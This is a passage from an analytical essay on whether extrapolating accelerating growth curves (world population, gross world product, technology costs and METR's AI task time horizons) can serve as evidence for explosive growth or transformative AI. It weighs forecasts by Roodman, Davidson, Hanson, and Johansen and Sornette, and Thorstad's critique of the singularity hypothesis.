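For three decades the formula seemed, if anything, to underestimate population growth. The mathematician James Serrin checked it in a 1975 letter to *Science* and found population on or slightly ahead of schedule. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published another check, *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the date. On the UN's current estimates, population fell behind at about that time.

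These checks compared the formula's population figures with the actual ones, which was a slow way to detect the problem. Under the formula, the growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, so it should have averaged 1.8% a year in the early 1970s and 2.0% in the late 1970s. The actual rates were about 1.9% and 1.8%. Growth therefore fell below the formula's rate in the mid-1970s, around the time of Serrin's letter, but the actual population was by then so far above the formula's figure that the formula took almost twenty years to reach it. For forecasts of accelerating growth, it is therefore better to check the growth rate first.

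Von Foerster and colleagues thought they were extrapolating only a little, because the date was just 4% beyond their last observation, counting years from the birth of Christ. The extrapolation is much larger when measured in doublings. Their curve doubles nearly five times between year 0 and 1958, and another 3.4 times by mid-2020.

They also calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These imaginary forecasts agree with one another because population kept accelerating up to 1960. Their agreement can make the forecast seem to have been closing in on the truth for a thousand years, but it could not show that the acceleration would continue.

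Roodman suspects that von Foerster and his coauthors chose the date somewhat informally and then fitted the rest of the formula around it. The date was also von Foerster's birthday, and an error of 5.5 years is too large to justify naming a day. But the joke had a serious argument behind it, that food would not limit population because technology had kept up for a hundred generations and would do so for at least three more. They wrote that their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" instead of starving. They therefore called for a "peoplo-stat", which would hold population steady by keeping families to a little over two children.

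Women now have about 2.2 children on average, largely because people had smaller families as they grew richer. The formula had no variable for this. Futility Closet's *No Vacancy* (2007) reads the forecast more generously, as a warning that some fundamental change had to come before 2026. On that reading the forecast was right, but it predicted only that the formula would stop working. It did not predict whether smaller families or famine would be the cause, or that the change would begin about fifty years before 2026.

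### The receding explosion year

Forecasts of GWP have begun to drift in the same way. Adding the data from 2000 to 2019 moved Roodman's median explosion year from 2031 to 2047, so the explosion was 31 years away in the first forecast and 28 in the second.

The superexponential law explains why this happens. Under it, the time left before the explosion depends only on B and the current growth rate:

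tc − t = 1/(B × growth rate)

If B is 0.55 and growth stays at 3.6% a year, the predicted explosion will still be about 50 years away in 2040 and in 2060. Roodman's date is nearer only because the fitted trend is well above recorded growth.

Growth has continued to fall short of the fitted trend since 2019. If output had followed the trend, it would now be growing by 9 or 10% a year, about three times the rate the International Monetary Fund expects for 2026. For world population, the date at which the fitted curve goes to infinity has moved from 2026 in the 1960 paper to 2175 in Roodman's fit, though Roodman used a longer record and a different method.

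The predicted date of the explosion has kept moving later, so the forecast has been wrong in the same direction for decades. A reader in 2000 who took the standard error literally would have been too confident, though the delay doesn't prove that the explosion will never come.

### Technology costs

Other curves with no detailed mechanism behind them have predicted well. The best evidence comes from technology costs. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues collected 10 to 39 years of cost and production data for each of 62 technologies, from chemicals to computer hardware. They fitted six proposed laws to the early part of each series and compared the laws' predictions with the later data, a method called *hindcasting*.

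Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage with every doubling of total past production, predicted costs best. A generalized version of Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, did almost as well. The two were hard to tell apart because production usually grew exponentially, in which case both laws predict the same path. Their predictions would differ if production suddenly sped up or stopped. Errors grew steadily as forecasts extended further into the future, with the square root of the typical logarithmic error rising by about 0.025 for each year ahead.

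Farmer and François Lafond worked out how much error to expect in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), using 53 technologies. In the simplest version of their model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock with variance σ². A forecaster estimates the constant from m years of data and extends it τ years ahead. The shocks along the way add τσ² to the variance of the forecast. The estimated constant has a variance of σ²/m, and since the forecast multiplies that error by τ, it adds τ²σ²/m. Altogether the variance is

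σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

The second term is larger than the first when the forecast covers more years than the data. The table shows the factor by which a typical forecast is off if yearly shocks are about 10%.

| Years ahead | With 5 years of data | With 20 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 1.9 |

Real shocks are also correlated from one year to the next, which makes the errors larger, and the full model allows for this. Farmer and Lafond tested the model by making thousands of forecasts, each from five years of data and up to twenty years ahead. After they adjusted for each technology's volatility and the length of the forecast, the errors followed nearly the same distribution across technologies. Someone forecasting the price of solar panels can therefore use the history of other technologies to estimate how large the error might be, but someone forecasting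 the growth of the world economy has no other world economies to use in this way.

Solar power also shows that a fitted curve can forecast better than a more detailed model. *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (Rupert Way and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections of solar costs for 2010 to 2020 from large models of energy and the economy. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and every projection was below 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year. Extending the older trend, a fall of around 10% a year, would have been more accurate than any of these projections. Extra detail improves a forecast only if it is correct, and many of these models included limits on how cheap solar power could become or how quickly it could spread.

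### Forecasting competitions

Since 1982, the statistician Spyros Makridakis has run competitions in which forecasters predict withheld values from large collections of business and economic data. The third, reported in 2000, compared 24 methods on 3,003 time series. Makridakis and Michèle Hibon concluded that complex methods did not necessarily predict better than simple ones. One likely reason is overfitting, and another is that a pattern found in old data may have ended.

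Later results favor simple methods less. The fourth competition, in 2018, used 100,000 series. A hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network won, beating the organizers' benchmark by nearly 10%, although none of the six entries that used machine learning alone beat it. In the fifth, which involved predicting sales of Walmart products, machine-learning methods won outright. Training on 42,840 related series at once gave them enough data to estimate many parameters. A forecaster with 36 values of GWP is closer to the situation in the earlier competitions.

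In 1985 Everette Gardner and Eddie McKenzie proposed *damping* a trend, so that predicted growth shrinks by a constant fraction at each step. If output is growing by 3% a year and the fraction is a tenth, the forecast has it growing by 2.7% next year and 2.4% the year after. Damped trends have done well in the competitions, particularly at longer horizons, because unusually fast or slow growth tends not to last. A superexponential forecast instead raises the growth rate at each step. It has few parameters, which makes it simple in Akaike's sense, but it is much bolder than the forecasts of any of the simple methods that did well.

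The competitions cannot settle whether such bold forecasts are ever right. Their forecasts ran only six years ahead for annual series and eighteen months for monthly ones, and a method that always predicted a break in the trend would lose nearly every time, even if a few breaks were enormous.

### Forecasts of growth over many decades

Hardly anyone has tested growth forecasts over the time spans that matter for a growth explosion, because few forecasts are old enough. Paul Samuelson's textbook *Economics* contains one of the few. The 1961 edition suggested that Soviet national income might overtake American income as early as 1984 and probably by 1997. The 1980 edition moved the dates to 2002 and 2012. Like the predicted year of the explosion, the predicted date of overtaking stayed two or three decades away, until the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

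In *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (2014), Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers found that a country's growth rate in one decade is only weakly related to its rate in the next, and that very fast growth usually falls back towards the world average. World growth is steadier than growth in single countries because booms and slumps in different countries partly cancel out.

In *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting*, Ulrich Müller, James Stock and Mark Watson modelled income per person in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017 and projected it a century ahead. Because incomes in different countries partly rise and fall together, modelling them jointly narrowed the forecasts, but the range of possible incomes after a hundred years was still very wide.

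In a 2018 survey of economists by Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus, the combined forecast was that world income per person would grow by 2.1% a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. At the central rate, income would multiply by about 6.5 over the ninety years. A growth rate one standard deviation higher or lower would raise or lower the final income by a factor of about 2.7.

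These ranges reflect ordinary uncertainty, but nothing in Müller, Stock and Watson's model makes world growth speed up as output rises, even though the model lets growth rates drift. Its data also begin after the Industrial Revolution. A similar model fitted to the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries would probably have assigned a low probability to the growth of the twentieth. Müller, Stock and Watson's wide intervals are therefore weak evidence against explosive growth, just as Roodman's narrow ones are weak evidence for it.

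### The length of tasks that AI can do

One of the most closely watched curves in AI tracks the *time horizon* of AI models, as measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of software task that it completes in half of its attempts, where length is the time a human expert would need. In its first report on the measure, in March 2025, METR found that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It also noted that growth might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months.

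The best model at the time could do tasks of about one hour. At the seven-month pace, the 21 months between its release and November 2026 allow three doublings, for a forecast of 8 hours. Doubling every four months gives 38 hours.

The measurements came out close to the faster forecast. METR published its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), METR found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now roughly 3.6 months. The forecast from the trend since 2019 was too low by a factor of about five, while the forecast from the last year or so of data was about right, though a cautious forecaster would have given it less weight because it rested on so few models.

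Informed forecasters have guessed both too low and too high. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. In February, METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra then raised the year-end guess to over 100 hours, which now looks too high.

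The trend has also steepened. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. The latest figure is about 110 days. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola did, but the exponential underpredicted later progress. It is unclear whether progress is accelerating steadily or moved to a faster exponential around 2024. A similar question remains open for the world economy around 1800.

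Measuring such long tasks is difficult. Cotra reports that the February estimate had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned in May that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its task set at the time. The November update added longer tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. Dividing a 40-hour week by 2.3 still leaves 17 hours, about twice what the seven-month trend predicted.

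Increasing task length by the same factor may also not always take the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the curve's shape comes from measuring tasks by how long they take humans.

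A curve can also predict its own series well but be a poor guide to what people want to know. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's series with data on AI's performance in real work at OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time was 33 times the length based on OpenAI's data and 41 times the length based on Google's. Naam had to convert scores on a different index into task lengths, which may account for some of the gap. But METR also finds that AI does worse on messy tasks than on METR's self-contained ones, so some of the gap is probably real.

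### Why some curves held, and which ones people remember

The technology forecasts worked partly because there were dozens of similar series. When solar costs departed from their trend, forecasters could use the other technologies to estimate how large such departures usually are. METR's curve has fewer comparable series to support it, though METR has found similar trends in other areas of AI work. World output and world population are single series, so their forecast errors can be estimated only from the same curves that are in doubt.

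How far a forecast extends beyond its data also matters, but calendar time can be a misleading measure of that distance. The 1960 forecast failed even though it reached only 68 years past a record of two thousand years. Counting doublings seems better for population, but it would make the GWP forecast look fairly safe, because recorded output doubled more than fifteen times between 10,000 BCE and 2019, and explosive growth would begin after another three or four. However, output has doubled more than twice since 1970 without any lasting acceleration, and those doublings are the ones most like the next few.

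The clearest common feature of the successful cases is that the conditions behind the trend lasted. Manufacturers kept investing in cheaper solar panels, and AI companies kept increasing the computing power they used for training. The conditions behind the population curve changed, since families in 1975 were no longer making the same choices as families in 1900. A forecaster can watch for such changes without a complete theory of what drives the trend. The fall in birth rates, for example, was visible well before the population curve failed.

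Judging fitted curves by famous examples is risky, because people remember forecasts for being right or for being absurd. In 1965 Gordon Moore extended a few years of data to predict that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. Moore's law became famous because the prediction was roughly right. If a hundred engineers had drawn similar lines that year and ninety had been wrong, few people would know about the failures. The 1960 population forecast is remembered because it was absurd, and its memorable date helped.

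Testing a whole collection of series reduces selection bias but does not remove it. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and left out 13 that showed no clear improvement. Companies also rarely keep decades of cost data on products that failed. METR's series attracted attention because it was rising so quickly.

Growth forecasts go through a similar selection, because the ones people still discuss are mostly those whose dates have not arrived. Hanson's best-fitting hyperbola reached infinite output in 2004, and Roodman's method applied to De Long's data reached it in 2022. In 2001 Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette predicted a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years.

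## Whether a growth curve can be evidence for a coming change such as transformative AI

How much the explosion years still to come are worth as forecasts depends on which of three inferences someone draws from the growth record:

- *Continuation*: an accelerating law has described growth for millennia, so it will describe the coming decades too.
- *Breakdown*: the law leads to infinity, which is impossible, so some great change must come before the explosion year.
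- *Precedent*: growth has jumped to a much faster rate before, so it will probably do so again.

Extrapolating the curve gives a dated path for growth. Arguing that the curve must break down gives only a deadline for some change, and arguing from past accelerations gives the odds that another will come. None of these arguments involves AI, so any conclusion about AI needs support from elsewhere.

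### Does the old law still hold?

Bayes's theorem shows how much the long record can add to the case for continuation. The probabilities here are invented to illustrate the reasoning. Take two hypotheses:

- H1: the accelerating law still holds.
- H2: the law held until about 1960 and then ended, and growth has been roughly steady since.

Both hypotheses give the same probability to every figure before 1960, so thousands of years of good fit leave the odds between them exactly where they were. Only the later data can separate them. Suppose those data are five times as probable under H2, and someone started out with 30% for H1 and 70% for H2. The odds on H1 become

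(30/70) × (1/5) = 3/35

which is a probability of about 8%. If the later data favoured H2 by only 2 to 1, H1 would keep 18%, and at 20 to 1 it would keep 2%. The real ratio depends heavily on how large the random shocks are under H1. Large shocks make a slow decade unsurprising, but they also make fifty years of steady growth less probable than it would be under a hypothesis that predicted steadiness.

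Even with a probability of only 8%, H1 adds about 4 percentage points to the probability that growth reaches 30% a year by 2043, because the chance of that under the fitted curve is 50%.

This calculation unfairly favors H2, because whoever proposes it picks 1960 after seeing the slowdown. Roodman warns that declaring a complete break with the past risks "multiplying entities without necessity." To correct for the choice of date, suppose someone gave a 70% probability to the law ending during one of the roughly sixteen doublings of output since 10,000 BCE, but had no idea which. Each doubling would then get about 4.4%. The data up to 1960 rule out the earlier endings. Ignoring any later breaks, that leaves a weight of 4.4 for a break around 1960 and 30 for H1. The evidence favors the break by 5 to 1, which raises its weight only to 22, so H1 is more probable, at 58%.

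The long fit matters if a break could have come at any time, because the law held through many periods in which it could have failed. The best reply is that there was independent reason to expect a break at about the time it came. The demographic transition breaks the link from output to population, and demographers had described it well before 1960. The curve's fit to ancient output has no bearing on whether this explanation is right. Someone who accepts the explanation should be near the 8% figure, and someone who thinks it was made up to fit the slowdown should be nearer 58%.

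A third hypothesis complicates the choice:

- H3: acceleration is suspended, and it will resume if AI replaces the missing link between output and new ideas.

Until AI does that, H3 predicts the same growth as H2. If someone starts with 30% for H1, 40% for H2 and 30% for H3, the data since 1960 change these to about 8%, 53% and 39%, but the ratio of H2 to H3 stays at 4 to 3. No growth figure published so far could change that ratio, but evidence about the mechanism could. For example, a laboratory might double its spending on AI and make discoveries twice as fast without hiring anyone. If that result is three times as probable under H3 as under H2, it would put H3 ahead by 9 to 4.

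### Davidson's assessment

Davidson spent much of the early work on the explosive-growth report analysing Roodman's model. At first the model seemed better than standard forecasts, because it explains technological progress instead of assuming it and uses far more data. Davidson later became less impressed with it and came to prefer models in which ideas get harder to find, because they can account for both the steady growth since about 1900 and the earlier acceleration.

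In Davidson's view, Roodman's model in effect assumes that more output still leads to more people, which has not been true since about 1880. If advanced AI restored a similar link, Davidson would trust the model's forecasts. The model therefore describes growth after advanced AI arrives and cannot be used to predict when it will arrive. It would be circular to argue that AI must be coming by the 2040s because the curve predicts 30% growth by then and only AI could cause such growth.

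Davidson also thinks the model's dates are too early even for someone who ignores theory. Its median prediction for growth in 2020 was 7%, while the richest economies were growing at about 2%. Going from 2% to 7% takes 1.8 doublings of the growth rate, and another 1.8 lead to 24%. The model therefore places the economy already halfway to explosive growth. That first half should also take longer than the second, because under an accelerating law each doubling of the growth rate takes less time than the one before.

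When Davidson forced the model to start from 2% growth, the median date for 30% growth moved from 2043 to 2110 or later. Starting from 3.5%, the recent world average, gave a median of about 2075. These adjustments may go too far if growth has been unusually slow lately, and Davidson does not claim that they improve the model. Davidson would still give the adjusted forecasts more weight than the original ones, and concluded that the model is useful for indicating that growth could accelerate dramatically but is otherwise not very informative.

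### What the infinity could mean

Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, inferred a coming breakdown from accelerating growth. They fitted accelerating curves to world population, world output and six stock-market indices. They first used simple curves and estimated from the data the year in which each would reach infinity. This gave 2078 for population and about 2067 for the two American indices that produced reliable results. They then added oscillations that get faster as that year approaches, and settled on 2052, give or take ten years.

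They argued that in physics, an infinity in the equations signals that a system is about to change its behaviour abruptly, and they did not expect anything to actually become infinite. One of their examples is a coin spinning to rest on a table, which would turn infinitely many times in a finite period according to an equation without friction. A real coin speeds up in much the same way until friction takes over and stops it. They thought that the fall in population growth since 1970 was the beginning of such a transition, because it started 80 years before the predicted date, and 80 years is only 4% of the two thousand years they studied.

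The argument is right that a law reaching infinity in 2052 must fail before then. But exponential growth cannot continue forever either, so the infinity adds only a deadline for the failure. Growth can meet that deadline without anything dramatic happening, simply by ceasing to accelerate, as population growth did around 1970 by Johansen and Sornette's own account.

The breakdown inference also does not show what comes next. Johansen and Sornette described a severe recession in a world divided between rich fortresses and everyone else, a smooth transition to an economy in balance with nature, and a new era of accelerating growth after people settle other planets. AI is not among their scenarios. The inference is equally compatible with all of them, so it does not support any one in particular.

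Roodman discusses three ways to interpret the infinity in the GWP model. The simplest is that the model that best fits the past may predict the future poorly. Perhaps technology can progress only so far. In the half century after the first Moon landing and the first Boeing 747, aircraft and spacecraft changed much less than in the half century before. But earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of invention, and Roodman sees no way to tell whether this one is permanent.

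The model may also leave out something that matters only at very high growth rates. For example, in its equations, every innovation spreads around the world instantly. Roodman illustrates the effect of delays with an economy that moves forward one generation at a time, starting with one unit of each input and one unit of output. In each generation, every input grows by the amount of current output, and technology grows just as much. Annual output goes from 1 to 4, 36, 1,764, and then more than 3 million. Output never becomes infinite, but adding delays does little to make the forecast more ordinary. The model also fixes the shares of income that people invest, although people would surely change them if growth reached 1% an hour, and it leaves out the limits on energy from the sun and the Earth's interior.

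Roodman's broadest interpretation is that the human economy is unstable and could go sharply up or down. In one simulation, he added natural resources that renew slowly and that production uses up. The renewal brought the economic explosion forward by about a thousand years. As output soared, resources ran out and output fell to zero. Anyone in that economy who fitted a superexponential curve before the peak could have found a very good fit and would have predicted an explosion. A close fit to past growth therefore cannot show whether an economy is heading for abundance or collapse.

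The simulation leaves out how people respond to shortages, as Roodman points out, so it does not show that collapse is likely. The claim of instability also assumes that every major input grows with output, but population no longer does.

### Hanson's next growth mode

Hanson's forecast relies on precedent and doesn't need a smooth law. It assumes that new growth modes resemble earlier ones in two respects: how much output grows before the next mode takes over, and how much faster that next mode is. Each past mode then serves as a sample of what the next could be like. The results depend on which of Hanson's two fits is used:

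| | Sum of four exponentials | Three modes with adjustable transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of the current mode | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Possible doubling times of the next mode | 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years | 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks |
| Possible dates for the transition | 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162 | 1976, 1996 or 2072 |

A different way of counting doublings in the three-mode version, which Hanson prefers, gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. As an illustration, Hanson imagined a transition that first became noticeable in 2041. Within six years, the economy would grow by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years.

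Hanson called the estimate of about two weeks "remarkably precise", but the precision comes from the choice of fit. The two versions of the fit describe the past almost equally well, and together their doubling times range from 1.3 weeks to 4 years, a factor of about 160. The estimates also include a comparison between foraging and the growth of animal brains over 550 million years, which Hanson acknowledges was not obviously economic growth. Without that comparison, only two transitions remain, from foraging to farming and from farming to industry.

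Hanson tested the method by fitting both versions to data up to 1900. The sum of exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The preferred version predicted 22-fold, mainly because it had the industrial mode arriving in about 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concluded that estimates of timing are less reliable than estimates of growth rates. But industry was already growing in 1900, and forecasting a mode that has begun is easier than forecasting one that hasn't.

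A harder test is to imagine a forecaster in 1700 who knew only about foraging and farming. On Hanson's preferred figures, farming doubled output 246 times as fast as foraging, and foraging lasted for 8.9 doublings. If the next transition resembled that one, output would begin to double every 3.7 years sometime after 3200. The forecaster would have been right to expect much faster growth. But output has recently doubled about every 20 years, so the predicted growth was around five times too fast, and the date was more than a thousand years too late.

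We can also calculate what so few cases imply about the next transition. Suppose that every mode has the same chance of ending during each doubling, that nobody knows what that chance is, and that we start with a standard neutral prior for it. The first two modes lasted 8.9 and 7.6 doublings. By Hanson's measure the industrial mode had completed more than 9 by about 2000, and output has since more than doubled, so say 10.5 so far. These add up to 27, and the probability that the current mode lasts at least x more doublings is

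(27/(27 + x))²

At 3% growth, this gives about a one-in-four chance that the current growth mode ends within a century. The median time until it ends is about 260 years, and the middle 90% of the distribution runs from 16 to about 2,200 years. Two past transitions are enough to make another one this century a serious possibility, but they are almost no help in predicting which decade it would happen in.

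The calculation also assumes that a faster mode will follow when this one ends. Growth could instead settle at a slower rate. In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman gave significant weight to the possibility that all the episodes of acceleration are behind us. Roodman also observed that Hanson's reasoning need not stop at one new mode. If output doubled every few weeks in the next mode, the one after it could arrive within days and double output in seconds. Replacing the smooth curve with jumps therefore does not rule out a singularity. But the jump model is not a second, independent line of evidence, because it describes the same few periods of faster growth as the smooth curve.

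In a later abstract, Hanson says only that the record "weakly suggests" a faster mode within the next century, which is about as much as two transitions can support. The transitions also don't indicate what would cause the faster mode. Hanson suggested computers that replace most human labour, for reasons unrelated to the fit.

### Where the burden of proof lies

Most people who defend the use of the growth record do not use it to predict when transformative AI will arrive. *How does David Roodman’s world GDP model translate to TAI timelines* advises against doing so, because forecasts that use information about AI itself are better. It recommends using the model to answer claims that transformative AI would be unprecedented or deserves a very low prior probability. Cold Takes holds that a series of growth modes would also serve this purpose, though slightly less well than smooth acceleration.

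This defence is sound but limited. Someone who treats growth of 2% or 3% as the only reasonable default is generalizing from a century or two, and the long record shows that growth accelerated enormously to reach that rate. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* supports Davidson's appeal to humility by arguing that 120 years of steady growth is too little evidence to rule out an increase. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*, a debate about AI and growth, one side adds that China, South Korea and other East Asian economies have grown by more than 10% a year. Their growth shows that a society can change that quickly, but because they were adopting technology that already existed elsewhere, it doesn't show that the whole world can invent new technology at that pace.

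Roodman thinks even slight confidence in the accelerating law should affect a forecast. The law allows output to become infinite, so giving it any nonzero probability makes the *expected* value of future output infinite. That result deserves no weight, because it depends on the law's prediction of infinite output, which nobody believes. But slight confidence in the law matters even without that result, because a small chance that the law still holds, such as the 8% in the example, can account for a large share of the probability of extreme growth.

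Some precedents count against a coming acceleration. Conversable Economist argued in August 2026 that the past 150 years produced an extraordinary series of technologies that affected the whole economy, and that many of them automated part of research by providing better scientific tools. None raised the long-run growth rate of the United States above about 2%, and all of them may have been needed just to keep it there. The evidence from precedent therefore depends on what one counts, since history contains two big accelerations but also many major modern technologies that produced none. AI belongs with those technologies if it only helps researchers, as they did, but their record is less relevant if AI replaces researchers, which none of them could do.

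Models of AI and growth address that question directly, but their results also differ. Epoch AI's *AI and Explosive Growth Redux* reports simulations in which growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of useful tasks, and 30% a year when it has automated between 50% and 70% of them. That is far less than Jones thinks necessary. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* cites falling research productivity as a reason to doubt forecasts of explosive growth, but also includes the reply that the fall may not be steep enough to prevent it. Past growth data can't show which of these models is right, because no past economy had machines doing 30% of its work.

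The philosopher David Thorstad argues for a heavier burden of proof. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, attacks the claim that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt:

1. The claim is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence.
2. Ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation.
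3. A single bottleneck can slow the whole process.
4. Energy, money and the laws of physics limit how far hardware can improve.
5. Intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but exponential increases in computing have brought only steady, linear gains in chess ratings and weather prediction.

Thorstad also criticizes arguments that infer lasting growth from one fast period. David Chalmers argued that small increases in a designer's ability lead to large improvements in the machine, and gave Alan Turing's early work on computers as an example. Thorstad replies that this example comes from a single point in the process, before the easy discoveries had run out. He also cites the failed 1960 population forecast as a warning.

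These arguments seriously challenge the expectation that self-improvement will continue through many orders of magnitude. But the argument from performance measures has weakened. Thorstad asked for measures of ability that show sustained exponential growth, and METR's time horizon for software tasks is now a candidate, though task length may be a poor measure of intelligence. Data on world output cannot be used to rebut Thorstad, because they contain no information about how machine intelligence grows.

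Thorstad's case does not rule out transformative AI either. Thorstad distinguishes the claim under attack from weaker economic claims, calling the weaker ones "highly contentious" but worth serious consideration. Under Karnofsky's definition, AI that could do most of the world's paid work at a similar cost would be transformative even if it never improved itself and was no more intelligent than the people it replaced.
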